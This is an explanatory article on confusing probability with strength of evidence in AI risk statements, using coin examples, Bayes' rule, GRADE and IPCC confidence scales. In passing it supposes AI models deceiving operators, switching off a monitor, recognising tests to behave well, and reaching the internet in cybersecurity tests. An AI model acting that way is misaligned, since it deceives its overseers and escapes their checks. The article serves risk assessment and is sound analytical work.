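# Mistaking strength of evidence for probability in statements about AI risk

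## What probability and strength of evidence each measure

A statement about the risks of an artificial intelligence (AI) system usually includes both how likely a harm is and how good the evidence for that judgement is. Companies that build AI models publish such statements in their risk reports, and regulators, customers and outside reviewers act on them. Readers, and sometimes writers, mistake one for the other. For example, a company might write in a report, "There is limited evidence that the model would act against its operators", where the operators are the people and firms that run the model.

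The sentence would be true if the company had spent months trying to provoke the model into deceiving or sabotaging its operators and had seen almost no such behavior. It would also be true if nobody had run any tests, or if one team had caught the model switching off a monitor while another team, with a similar set-up, had seen it behave well every time. Somebody deciding whether to let the model manage a hospital's computers needs to know which of these happened. Months of failed attempts to provoke the model are a reason to worry a little less, a lack of testing is a reason to test, and conflicting results are a reason to find out what the two teams did differently.

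### The two quantities

Probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how likely an event or a claim is, given what the speaker knows. Someone who has seen the test results and someone who has not can therefore give different probabilities without either making a mistake. Strength of evidence is how much evidence supports a claim, and how good, relevant and consistent that evidence is. People usually express it in words such as "limited" or "robust". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, treats the two separately. *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier, 2023) notes that under the panel's guidance, ratings of confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically".

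Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) illustrates the difference with a die. Someone about to roll it has seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. Based on those sides alone, the probability of a star is 1/3. But only one of the six sides is known to have a star, so the evidence firmly supports a star to the extent of 1/6, which CSET calls Belief. Two sides are known to be blank, so a star is possible on the other four, giving a Plausibility of 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility represents ignorance, and it closes as the roller sees more sides.

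CSET advises asking separately how strong the evidence is for a risk and how strong it is against it. The invented sentence covers only the evidence for the risk. The evidence that the model would *not* act against its operators would be fairly strong after months of testing, but there would be none if no testing had been done.

### Coins, and Keynes on the weight of an argument

Two people can assign the same probability to an event when one has much stronger evidence than the other. Suppose each has a different bent coin and knows nothing about it in advance. One throws their coin 4 times and gets 2 heads, and the other throws theirs 1,000 times and gets 500. Both should put the probability of heads on the next throw at one half.

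Each person now throws ten more times and gets nine heads. If every degree of bias was equally plausible at the start, the probability of heads after *h* heads in *n* throws is (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The first person's probability rises from 3/6 to 12/16, or 75%, and the second person's from 501/1,002 to 510/1,012, or 50.4%. Before the extra throws, there was a 95% probability that the coin's true chance of heads was between about 15% and 85% given the short record, and between about 47% and 53% given the long one. The formula also gives one half for a coin that nobody has thrown, so you can't tell from the probability alone whether a coin has been thrown a thousand times or never.

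The economist John Maynard Keynes argued in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) that the probability of an argument depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, while what he called its weight depends on the total amount of relevant evidence. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but in his view it always adds weight. In one of his examples, one urn holds equal numbers of black and white balls, and another holds them in an unknown proportion, with each ball as likely to be black as white. The probability of drawing white is one half for both urns, but the weight is greater for the first.

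A claim and its negation always have the same weight, so a large body of tests gives equal weight to "this model is safe" and "this model is dangerous". Only the balance of results favours one over the other. Keynes also denied that extra weight makes an argument more likely to be correct. Someone who has seen 2 heads in 4 throws is right to put the probability of heads at one half, even if another person has seen a thousand throws. The longer record makes the estimate more stable, since each new result is likely to change it less.

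A narrow range often goes with a high weight of evidence, but they are different things. Keynes imagined data on which a quantity is most probably 5 but might be 6, 7, 8 or 9. Further evidence then rules out 6 and 7, which increases both the weight and the spread.

Keynes doubted that the theory of evidential weight had much practical significance, and he could find no principle for how much evidence to gather before acting. He did allow that when knowledge is slight but can be increased, the best course is often to get more of it. That advice is useful to anyone deciding whether to release a model or test it for another month.

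Peden (2018), in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"*, traces the idea further back, to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who compared a sample of 1,000 beans, half of them red, with a sample of 2. Peden also describes an objection to the claim that evidence always adds weight. In an example from the philosopher Brian Weatherson, a poker player wonders whether an opponent holds a straight flush. Knowing only the deck, the player can calculate the exact chance, which is 40 hands out of 2,598,960, or about 1 in 65,000. Then the opponent smiles oddly, and the player remembers some past bluffs. The player now has more relevant evidence but a much vaguer idea of the probability. A tester who finds an ambiguous remark about avoiding oversight in a model's written reasoning is in a similar position. The objection seems right for strength of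 evidence, which depends on quality and consistency as well as amount, and can therefore fall when awkward new evidence arrives.

Pooling people's opinions also hides the weight of the evidence behind them. *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* (Babic, Gaba and colleagues, 2025) describes Ahmed, who has seen 30 heads in 100 throws, and Beatrice, who has seen 3 in 10. Each gives heads a probability of 0.3, so their average is also 0.3, but the average does not show whether the pair should react to the next throw like someone who has seen 10 throws, 100 or 110. If Beatrice's ten throws were among Ahmed's hundred, the pair has seen only 100. Similarly, three reports on AI risk that rest on the same set of tests of one model amount to one piece of evidence, however many experts signed them.

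### What a search that finds nothing shows

Many reassuring statements about AI models are based on somebody looking for a dangerous behaviour and not finding it. The more likely the search was to find the behaviour if it was there, the more this result should lower the probability that the model has it.

If 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden problem, the probability that a given model has it is 10% before any test. This is called the prior probability, or prior. A test that catches the problem 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm flags 90 models and passes 910. Ten of the models that pass have the problem, so the probability for a model that passed is 10/910, or about 1.1%. A test that catches the problem only 10% of the time, also with no false alarms, passes 990 models, 90 of which have the problem. The probability for a model that passed is then 90/990, or about 9.1%. Two companies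 whose models passed these tests could both truthfully write that testing found no evidence of the problem, although the first test lowered the probability about ninefold and the second barely lowered it.

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. With *p* for the prior and *d* for the chance that the test catches the problem when it is present:

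probability after a clean result = *p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*))

The numerator is the chance that the problem exists and the test misses it. The denominator adds the chance that there is no problem. If *d* is zero, as it effectively is when nobody tests, the result equals the prior.

| Prior | After a clean result, test catches 10% | Test catches 50% | Test catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
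| 1% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 47.4% | 33.3% | 9.1% |

Someone who starts at 10% and runs a weak test can end up at 9.1%, the same probability as someone who starts at 50% and runs a strong one. If a report gives only the final probability, readers can't tell which of these happened.

The hard part in practice is knowing *d*. The search for Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, shows how an overestimate can mislead. Ships listened for 31 days for the underwater beacons on the two flight recorders and heard nothing. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) estimated how much this should lower the probability that the wreck lay in each patch of sea floor. They put the chance of hearing a working beacon at 0.9 and the chance that a beacon had survived the crash at 0.8. If the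 two beacons survived or failed independently, the ships had a 0.92 chance of hearing at least one. If they survived or failed together, the chance was 0.72. The weighted average was 0.77, so the probability of every patch the ships had covered was multiplied by 0.23, before rescaling.

The wreck lay in an area that the ships had covered thoroughly. Investigators later recovered a beacon that gave no signal even on a fully charged battery. Stone and colleagues had doubted the beacons enough to draw a second map assuming both had failed, and the wreck lay in a high-probability area of that map. Searchers found it in April 2011, after a week's work guided by the team's analysis. Stone and colleagues wrote that, in hindsight, it would have been better to include beacon failure in the calculation from the start.

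The same correction applies to a test of an AI model. If there is an even chance that the 90% test is blind to the problem, perhaps because the model recognises the test and behaves well, one clean result lowers the probability of the problem from the 10% prior to 5.8%, not to the 1.1% that the simple calculation gave. A second clean result from the same test lowers it to 5.3%, and a hundred more would leave it there, because repeating the test makes a miss by bad luck less likely but can't reveal a problem the test is blind to.

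A large search can also have a gap. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and it disclosed three incidents. The scan had missed a set of transcripts in which Claude had the same access. Anthropic later found and scanned those, discovered a fourth incident, and widened the search to some 481 million transcripts. The first scan had no chance of catching an incident in the transcripts it left out, however many others it covered.

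### Where the two quantities meet

Strength of evidence and probability are separate, but thin evidence leaves a probability close to the prior, as the 10% column of the table shows. A writer with thin evidence who gives a probability is therefore mostly reporting a prior, and should say whether it came from expert opinion, the record of similar systems, or a guess.

Conflicting evidence can also leave the probability at the prior. Suppose that two independent tests each catch 90% of bad models and wrongly flag 10% of sound ones, and that a model fails one and passes the other. The two results cancel, and a 10% prior stays at 10%. The probabilities in the three situations behind the invented sentence are therefore roughly 1% (good tests, nothing found), 10% (no tests) and 10% (tests in conflict). The probability alone doesn't distinguish the last two, though the company with conflicting tests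 has a failed test to investigate.

Conversely, a probability near 0 or 1 needs strong support, though not necessarily from a test. The poker player's 1 in 65,000 comes from knowing what is in the deck, without seeing anyone's cards. But someone who calls a catastrophe "very unlikely" after a weak test is relying on a very low prior, and needs to justify that prior. (Events too rare for any test record to be long enough need separate calculations.) Anthropic argued in a February 2026 risk report that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was "very low". METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged in its original review that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. This judgement concerns the strength of the evidence, so the risk itself could still be very low or a good deal higher.

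### The two errors

The first error is to treat weak evidence of a harm as evidence that the harm is unlikely. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes an example from medicine, a trial that compared two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100. If a worthwhile difference between the treatments existed, the trial had a 5% chance of producing a statistically significant result. By the usual convention, it also had a 5% chance of producing one if there was no difference. A non-significant result was therefore equally probable in both cases and gave no evidence about which was true. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their data were compatible with a difference in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

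The mistake can persist through a whole series of studies. Of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks, only five showed a statistically significant effect, and doctors were slow to appreciate the drugs' value. A combined analysis of the trials found that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. Altman and Bland advise anyone who hears that there is "no evidence" to ask first whether there is any information at all. Their title, "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", overstates the case a little as a rule. A search that would very probably have found the problem, and did not, is evidence of absence, as the drop in probability from 10% to 1.1% shows.

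The opposite error is to conclude that something is likely because the evidence about it is strong. If a coin lands heads 10 times in 1,000 throws, that is excellent evidence that heads is improbable. With AI the error tends to be subtler, because the strong evidence is often for a related claim. Suppose researchers build a scenario that gives a model a motive and an opportunity to deceive its operators, and it deceives them in 80% of hundreds of recorded runs. That is strong evidence that the model can deceive its operators and will do so in such a scenario. How often it does so in ordinary use depends on how often such scenarios arise, which the experiment doesn't measure. If they arise once in 10,000 uses, they lead to deception in 8 uses out of 100,000. Over 100 million uses that would still be 8,000 cases, so the finding shouldn't be ignored just because deception is improbable in any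 one use.

A positive test result can also make a rare problem seem more probable than it is. Suppose 10 models in 1,000 have the problem, and a test catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It flags 9 bad models and 99 sound ones, so the probability that a flagged model has the problem is 9/108, or about 8%. The flag raises the probability about eightfold, from 1%, which may be reason enough to keep the model off the hospital's computers until someone investigates, even though the model is probably sound.

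## Labelling claims by the kind of evidence behind them

A writer can label a claim by the kind of evidence behind it. Five labels cover most claims about AI risk: "measured", "peer-reviewed", "expert judgement", "extrapolated" and "speculative". They are quick to apply and help readers trace a claim to its basis. But readers can easily mistake the labels, in that order, for a scale from likely to unlikely.

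| Label | What a reader can conclude | What a reader can't conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | Somebody recorded this result in the conditions they describe | It holds in other conditions, for other models, or for a broader claim |
| Peer-reviewed | Other researchers examined the work before publication | Anyone repeated the work, or the main claim is a measurement |
| Expert judgement | People who know the subject hold this view | They have data, or reached the view independently |
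| Extrapolated | The claim follows from data plus an assumption, such as a trend continuing | The assumption is true |
| Speculative | Somebody has described a way it could happen | It is improbable |

The claim that some model released next year will have a flaw its developers missed is almost certainly true, even though it is an extrapolation at best, since nobody has data on a model that doesn't exist yet.

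The label "measured" is misleading when a claim is broader than what was measured. GPQA is a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, of which experts with doctorates answer about 65% correctly. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examines three claims that people might base on a high GPQA score. It concludes that the score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The claim that it can answer graduate-level questions across specialised sciences needs more evidence, such as open-ended questions and tests in medicine or engineering. The score largely fails to support the claim that the model has general reasoning ability. A company could still label all three claims "measured" and cite the same score.

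### Four properties that a label merges

Strength of evidence has several parts, and a single label hides how they differ. Publication status is whether the work is public and what review it has had. Directness is how closely what was studied matches what is claimed. Quantity is how much independent evidence there is, and agreement is how far experts share the same view.

Direct evidence, outside review and expert agreement don't always occur together. A company's records of how its own model behaves in use may provide plenty of direct evidence even if nobody outside the company has seen them. A peer-reviewed survey of researchers about AI in 2040 may show wide agreement, but it contains no direct evidence about 2040. Agreement among experts is weaker evidence when they all rely on the same tests.

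Two measurements of the same quantity can provide evidence of very different strength. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) describes two hypothetical hospitals that use the same diagnostic AI system and both find it 94% accurate. One introduced it through a randomised rollout, logs every case where a clinician overrides it, monitors it for drift and keeps records that an outsider can audit. The other let clinicians use it as they liked and has only the accuracy figure. Both figures can correctly be labelled "measured", but only the first hospital can show whether the system improved on earlier care.

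One remedy is to score the properties separately. *Towards a Synthesis* uses a "pedigree matrix", in which experts rate a number from 0 (weak) to 4 (strong) on each of four criteria: its proxy, its empirical basis, the rigour of the method and its validation. A proxy is a stand-in for the quantity of interest, as a benchmark score is for usefulness at work. A figure with a rigorous method and a poor proxy then gets a high score for method and a low score for proxy, whereas a single label would hide the poor proxy.

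Labels also leave out how much the evidence should change anyone's mind. The Government of Canada's *Science Shorts 3* defines strong evidence as evidence that changes scientists' belief in a claim a lot, compared with what they would believe without it. By that definition, a clean result is strong evidence if the test is good and weak evidence if the test is poor, but it gets the label "measured" either way.

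### Four claims, sorted by evidence and probability

Real claims about AI fall into all four combinations of strong or thin evidence and high or low probability.

| | Common or probable | Rare or improbable |
|---|---|---|
| **Well evidenced** | AI models can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry (Salaudeen and colleagues, 2025) | A cybersecurity test in which Claude could reach the internet leads to an incident: three in roughly 141,000 transcripts (Anthropic, 2026) |
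| **Thinly evidenced** | AI models that score well on GPQA can also answer graduate-level questions in other specialised sciences (Salaudeen and colleagues, 2025) | Anthropic's models cause a catastrophe by automating research and development: risk "very low" (Anthropic, February 2026) |

The two claims on the left are about what models can do, and writers often use such claims as a step in an argument about misuse. The claim at the bottom left rests on thin evidence if GPQA is all a reader has, but it is still probable, because a model that does well in three different sciences is likely to do well in a fourth. The claim at the bottom right comes from the risk report that, in METR's judgement, did not adequately support its conclusion. Its place in the "improbable" column is therefore Anthropic's judgement, and better evidence could move it. Claims in the top row are less likely to change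 columns.

The columns also depend on what the writer counts. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that a harm can be improbable in any one interaction and much more probable over a year of use by many people. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of one in 47,000. If that rate held and each run were independent, another 141,000 runs would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one more incident. Both "rare" and "expected" could be accurate descriptions of the incident, so the claim needs a unit such as "per test" or "per year".

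### Why labels follow a harm's age

People can only measure what has already happened. Suppose a harm has a steady 1% chance of happening each year. There is an 82% chance that it won't happen in the first 20 years, and until it does, the best available label for a claim about it is "extrapolated" or "speculative". Once it happens, the label becomes "measured", and after researchers write it up, "peer-reviewed". The yearly chance was 1% throughout, though observers who had been unsure of it would reasonably raise their estimate after the event.

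A risk can also be unlikely even when the evidence for it is strong. If thousands of people exploited a flaw in a model that its developer has since withdrawn, the flaw keeps its "measured" label, although the chance of anyone exploiting it again is close to zero.

Peer review adds a further delay. *GRADE guidelines 26* (Santesso, Glenton and colleagues, 2020), a guide to wording the results of medical reviews, reports a survey from March and April 2018. The journal accepted the article about a year and a half later. An AI developer can replace a model in less time than that, so a peer-reviewed finding may describe a system that few people still use, and the only evidence about the current one may be its developer's own testing.

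Sorting risks by evidence label therefore tends to put familiar harms first and unprecedented ones last, whatever their probability. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) advises assessors to start with a list of possible outcomes that includes some with no record of occurring, so that they don't overlook rare, severe ones. An unprecedented event can only enter such a list through extrapolation or speculation.

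### GRADE: a label that becomes a likelihood

In medicine, reviewers widely use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate how certain they are about the effect of a treatment. Its designers chose to express the ratings in words of likelihood. Its four levels are defined below in wording from Santesso and colleagues, which *Corticosteroids for improving patient-relevant outcomes in HELLP syndrome*, a clinical review, reproduces in full.

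| Certainty | Definition, shortened | Recommended wording |
|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect lies close to the estimate | The treatment reduces deaths |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different | The treatment probably (or likely) reduces deaths |
| Low | The true effect may be substantially different | The treatment may reduce deaths, or the evidence suggests that it does |
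| Very low | The true effect is likely to be substantially different | The evidence is very uncertain about the effect on deaths |

Reviewers start randomised trials at high certainty and other studies of treatments at low. They then rate the evidence down for any of five reasons:

- risk of bias, meaning flaws in how researchers ran the studies
- inconsistency, where studies disagree
- indirectness, where the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those of interest
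- imprecision, where there are too few data to pin the effect down
- publication bias, where researchers or journals leave some results unpublished

They can also rate evidence up, for example if the effect is very large or grows with the dose.

*Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explains how reviewers judge imprecision. They choose a threshold, such as the smallest benefit that patients would consider important, and check whether the 95% confidence interval (the range of effects that the data leave plausible) crosses it. In trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the drugs led to 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. If reviewers set the threshold at 5 fewer deaths per 1,000, the interval doesn't cross it, and if the evidence has no other flaws, they would write that the drugs have an important benefit. If they set it at 10, the interval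 does cross it, and they would write that the drugs *likely* have an important benefit. Whether they add "likely" to a claim based on the same data therefore depends on a judgement about what matters to patients.

Santesso and colleagues make a reasonable case for stating the size of an effect and the certainty of the evidence in one sentence. A review of fee waivers for cataract surgery found that nearly twice as many people had the operation when it was free (a ratio of 1.94), but the certainty of the evidence was low. If the reviewers had written only that waivers increase surgery, readers would have taken an uncertain result as settled. Phrases reviewers used instead, such as "limited evidence" and "no evidence to support", confused people in other ways. A fixed set of words at least makes reviews consistent, and it can also describe the size of the effect, for example by saying that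 a treatment may result in a "large" or "slight" reduction.

Santesso and colleagues tested the wording in workshops and a survey of 110 people, most of them specialists in review methods. Of the 85 who answered the question, 84 agreed that statements should reflect both the size of the effect and the certainty of the evidence. Respondents were less happy with the words for low certainty. Some complained that "may" could mean "may or may not", and 57% found "suggests" unacceptable. The researchers had planned to revise any statement that more than 40% rejected, but they kept "suggests", partly because written comments favoured it. The survey measured whether people who produce and use reviews accept the words, not what patients or officials understand by them.

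The most basic mistake a reader can make with this wording is to confuse the probability that a treatment works with the probability that it will help a particular patient. Corticosteroids "likely" have an important benefit in pneumonia, but 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients means that the drug saves about 3% of them.

Readers may also attach a number to the word, although GRADE has no scale that ties "likely" or "may" to percentages. The implied probabilities can be surprisingly high. If imprecision is the only flaw and there is no other evidence, the confidence interval gives a rough probability. For corticosteroids in pneumonia, the probability that the benefit exceeds 10 deaths per 1,000 is about 95%, and the recommended word is "likely". Guyatt and colleagues also describe trials of a reduced dose of corticosteroids for vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. The lower dose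 led to 21 fewer deaths per 1,000, with a confidence interval from 60 fewer to 36 more. The same calculation gives a probability of about 67% for an important reduction in deaths and nearly 80% for any reduction. Because the interval includes both important benefit and important harm, reviewers rate the evidence down twice and write "may", which many people would take to mean much less than 67%.

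The vasculitis case also shows that the wording can determine the rating. Guyatt and colleagues advise reviewers who are unsure whether to rate the evidence down one level or two to choose the sentence, "likely" or "may", that conveys the better message, and to rate accordingly. That is sensible for a clinician who reads only the sentence, but a reader who treats the rating as a separate check on the sentence would count one judgement twice.

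These problems would grow if writers borrowed the wording for AI risk. Nobody can run a randomised trial of a catastrophe. Reports of harm from everyday AI use are not randomised either, so they would start at low certainty. Unless reviewers rated that evidence up, a harm that people record every day could be described as something AI "may" cause. An unprecedented harm would get "may" or "very uncertain" whether its probability was 1% or 60%. GRADE is designed to rate the effects of treatments and has no separate rating for the probability of an event.

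### Strength of knowledge: a rating beside the probability

Terje Aven, a risk researcher at the University of Stavanger in Norway, has developed a method in which an analyst states a probability and then rates the "strength of knowledge" behind it as weak, medium or strong. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014), in *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty*, write the probability of an event A as P(A | K), where K is the analyst's background knowledge. Two equal probabilities can rest on very different background knowledge, as with the two bent coins.

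Some statisticians reply that probability already expresses all uncertainty, and that people should get better at assigning it. Flage and colleagues accept this for someone who assesses a risk and then decides what to do about it, because that person knows what the number rests on. Usually, though, analysts give their numbers to somebody else, such as a politician or a hospital manager, who can't see the background knowledge behind them unless the analyst describes it. When that knowledge is poor, Flage and colleagues advise analysts to keep giving an exact probability and to describe the knowledge beside it.

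Knowledge counts as weak if the assumptions are strong simplifications, data are missing or unreliable, experts disagree, or nobody understands the phenomenon well enough to predict it. It counts as strong only if the assumptions are very reasonable, reliable data are plentiful, experts broadly agree, and the models are accurate enough. Anything in between is medium. Analysts should also check how much the result depends on each assumption. For instance, if a risk analysis of a chemical plant assumes that leaking gas ignites at once, they can recalculate the expected deaths for a 30-second delay.

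An analyst could do the same for an AI model with the assumption that it behaves in tests as it does in use. A company might write: "We put the probability that the model has the hidden problem at 1.1%. Our knowledge is weak, because we can't rule out that the model recognises the test. If there is a 50% chance that the test can't detect the problem, the probability is 5.8%." A hospital manager who reads this learns the estimate, the reason to doubt it and roughly how much that doubt could change it.

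Aven, in *Representing and expressing uncertainties and risk in a scientific context*, applies the same idea to the word "safe". On this view, food is safe if the probabilities of bad outcomes are small enough and the knowledge supporting them is strong enough. A developer that has barely tested a model could meet the first condition by guessing low probabilities, but it could not meet the second.

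Some evidence suggests that specialists like the approach. Thekdi and Aven (2025) asked risk analysts to judge different ways of describing a risk, and the descriptions rated most appropriate included judgements of knowledge as well as probabilities. This doesn't show whether decision-makers choose better with the extra rating. Taarup (2025), in *The Use of Expert Knowledge in the Danish National Risk Profile*, calls for more debate on how well such ratings work in national risk reports. AI evaluators seldom consider this question. Wilson and colleagues reviewed studies of fairness in AI hiring tools and found that 75% of the time the researchers reported results without even an estimate of how much they might vary.

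The rating has weaknesses. *Evidence assessment schemes for semi-quantitative risk analyses* (Goerlandt and Reniers, 2017) examines a later version in which analysts rate each of the four aspects as strong, medium or weak, and the overall rating equals the lowest. Only one of the 81 possible combinations is rated strong overall. An analyst with good data, agreeing experts and sound assumptions, who uses no model, gets a strong rating. If a colleague adds a crude model to the same evidence, the rating drops to weak. Most work on severe AI risk would probably rate as weak on at least one aspect, so the overall rating would hardly distinguish one assessment from another, and the reason for the rating matters more. A weak rating doesn't mean that the analysts did poor work. Wilson and colleagues note that a sound assessment with little data can be better than one with more data and hidden assumptions.

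Analysts can also undo the separation. Goerlandt and Reniers quote a 2013 article in which Aven suggests that an analyst can move a risk score up a category if knowledge is medium or weak. Nearly every score would then rise. A medium risk on weak evidence would get the same score as a high risk on strong evidence, although the first may call for more research and the second for action now. Weak evidence makes a risk look bigger in Aven's score, whereas it makes an effect sound less likely in GRADE's wording. Printing the probability and the evidence rating side by side avoids both distortions.

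## Rating evidence and likelihood together: the IPCC's method

For about twenty years, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has told its authors to rate both the probability of a finding and the evidence behind it. Its current method dates from 2010. Hundreds of scientists have used it since, and researchers have studied how well they apply it.

### How authors rate a finding

IPCC authors work in chapter teams and review published research. Their instructions are in the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), and there are three steps:

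1. Rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, taking account of its type, amount, quality and consistency. Rate the agreement on the finding as low, medium or high.
2. Combine the two into a level of confidence: very low, low, medium, high or very high.
3. If it is possible to put a probability on the finding, and confidence is high or very high, add a likelihood term.

Authors can stop after any step. A finding with limited evidence and low agreement gets no confidence level, only those two ratings. No formula turns a pair of ratings into a confidence level, so two teams could assign different levels to the same evidence. Authors must always explain in the chapter how they judged the evidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues call this explanation a traceable account. They also warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that members write down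 their own ratings before the discussion starts.

How a team states a finding depends on what it knows. If authors can't tell whether a quantity will rise or fall, they describe only the evidence and the level of agreement. If they know the direction, or the size to within a factor of ten, they usually give a confidence level. If they can give a range, they can use likelihood terms, and if they can work out a full probability distribution, they should present it.

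| Likelihood term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so something with a 99.5% probability is both "likely" and "virtually certain". Dethier finds it unclear whether a team that writes "likely" means to rule out "virtually certain". The bottom of the scale is a bigger problem for anyone writing about catastrophes, because a 1 in 100 chance and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance are both "exceptionally unlikely", although the first is ten thousand times as large as the second. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a specific range, such as 90–95%, when authors have enough information to give one.

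IPCC authors may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that nobody knows. They could use it for the chance of heads on a coin that has landed heads 500 times in 1,000 throws. For a coin that nobody has thrown, they would report limited evidence and give no likelihood.

Under these rules, the invented sentence about "limited evidence that the model would act against its operators" would be replaced by one of three statements, so the reader could tell which situation the company was in. If months of good tests had given consistent results, the company could call the behaviour "very unlikely", since the earlier calculation gave 1.1%. If it had run no tests, it would report limited evidence without giving a likelihood. If two teams had got opposite results, it might write "medium evidence, low agreement".

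The method works less well when the authors doubt the test. A 50% chance that the test could detect nothing raised the probability from 1.1% to 5.8%, which is still "very unlikely", so readers could learn of the doubt only from the confidence rating. But authors are supposed to drop the likelihood term when their confidence is below high.

### The 2013 statement on climate sensitivity

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is how much the planet would eventually warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. The IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report stated that it is positive, without rating that claim, and then gave three ranges for it.

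| Warming from doubled carbon dioxide | Likelihood | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Between 1.5°C and 4.5°C | Likely (66–100%) | High |
| Below 1°C | Extremely unlikely (0–5%) | High |
| Above 6°C | Very unlikely (0–10%) | Medium |

The probabilities came from studies that combined several kinds of evidence, such as recent warming, ancient climates, and the cooling that follows volcanic eruptions.

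The first row allows a probability of up to 34% for warming outside the main range. The other two rows allow at most 5% below 1°C and 10% above 6°C. If the full 34% lies outside the main range, at least 19% must fall in the gaps, between 1°C and 1.5°C or between 4.5°C and 6°C. The statement doesn't divide that share between the two gaps. Someone planning sea defences can learn only that the probability of warming above 4.5°C is at most 34%.

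The confidence column shows that the evidence against very high warming was weaker than the evidence against very low warming. "Medium confidence" doesn't mean that the claim about 6°C has a 50% chance of being wrong, though a reader might take it that way.

The third row breaks one of the IPCC's own rules. *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010), which explains what changed between the fourth and fifth reports, restricts likelihood terms to findings with high or very high confidence. But Mastrandrea and colleagues also encourage authors to report on unlikely outcomes that would have large impacts, with numbers if possible, and the evidence on such outcomes is usually thinner. In 2013 the IPCC broke the rule in order to follow this advice. That seems the better choice, because without the third row readers would have had no separate figure for the most dangerous part of the range.

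### How confidence lost its numbers

The IPCC's first report, in 1990, gave a range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C for climate sensitivity, with a best estimate of 2.5°C, but gave no probability that the true value lay inside the range. The third report, in 2001, repeated the range with no confidence rating, although scientists understood the subject much better by then. It also projected warming of 1.4°C to 5.8°C over the 21st century, a range that combined six emissions scenarios with nine climate models and had no probability attached. The IPCC (2007) counted this as a failure in dealing with uncertainty, because readers widely cited the range but could not easily interpret it.

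For its fourth report, the IPCC (2005) gave authors a likelihood scale close to the present one and a confidence scale that also had numbers.

| Confidence | Chance of being correct, 2005 definition |
|---|---|
| Very high | At least 9 out of 10 |
| High | About 8 out of 10 |
| Medium | About 5 out of 10 |
| Low | About 2 out of 10 |
| Very low | Less than 1 out of 10 |

The fourth report used dice and coins to illustrate the difference between the confidence and likelihood scales. Authors can have high confidence that two rolls of a die are extremely unlikely to give two sixes (a 1 in 36 chance), or that a tossed coin is about as likely as not to land heads. The report's numerical definition of confidence made these otherwise clear examples confusing. Taken literally, "high confidence" about the coin meant an 8 in 10 chance that heads had a probability of around one half.

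The confidence and likelihood scales also overlapped, since "very high confidence" and "very likely" both meant roughly 90% or more. The working group on physical science mostly used likelihood, the group on the impacts of climate change used both scales, and the group on ways to limit it used neither, describing the evidence and agreement instead.

The fourth report notoriously stated that the Himalayan glaciers were "very likely" to melt completely by 2035, when the intended date was about three centuries later. Readers could not tell from the phrase "very likely" that the basis for the date was so poor.

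In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, a body set up by national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures. It recommended that authors give probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with sufficient evidence, and stop using the confidence scale to assign subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes. The IPCC kept the five confidence words, removed the numbers attached to them, and added the rule against reading confidence as a probability.

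"High confidence" means about an 8 out of 10 chance of being correct in the IPCC's 2007 report, but it has no numerical value in the 2013 report. The IPCC warned that this change made ratings in the two reports difficult to compare, so anyone quoting a rating needs to check which report it comes from.

Removing the numbers didn't settle the argument about what confidence is, because an author's confidence that a finding is valid still looks very much like a probability without a number. Supporters of the change can answer that authors may be able to judge the evidence without being able to defend a figure. This is a good reply for the ratings of evidence and agreement, but a weaker one for "high confidence", which in ordinary English means that the speaker thinks the claim is true.

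### Where the two ratings still mix

An IPCC author who gives a likelihood can leave out the confidence level if it is high or very high. For example, the 2013 report says that greenhouse gases likely caused between 0.5°C and 1.3°C of warming from 1951 to 2010, and gives no confidence rating. The omission means that confidence is at least high, but a reader who doesn't know the rule might think the IPCC was less sure of its evidence than if it had added "high confidence". The convention would be risky in statements about AI, where a missing evidence rating usually means that nobody rated the evidence.

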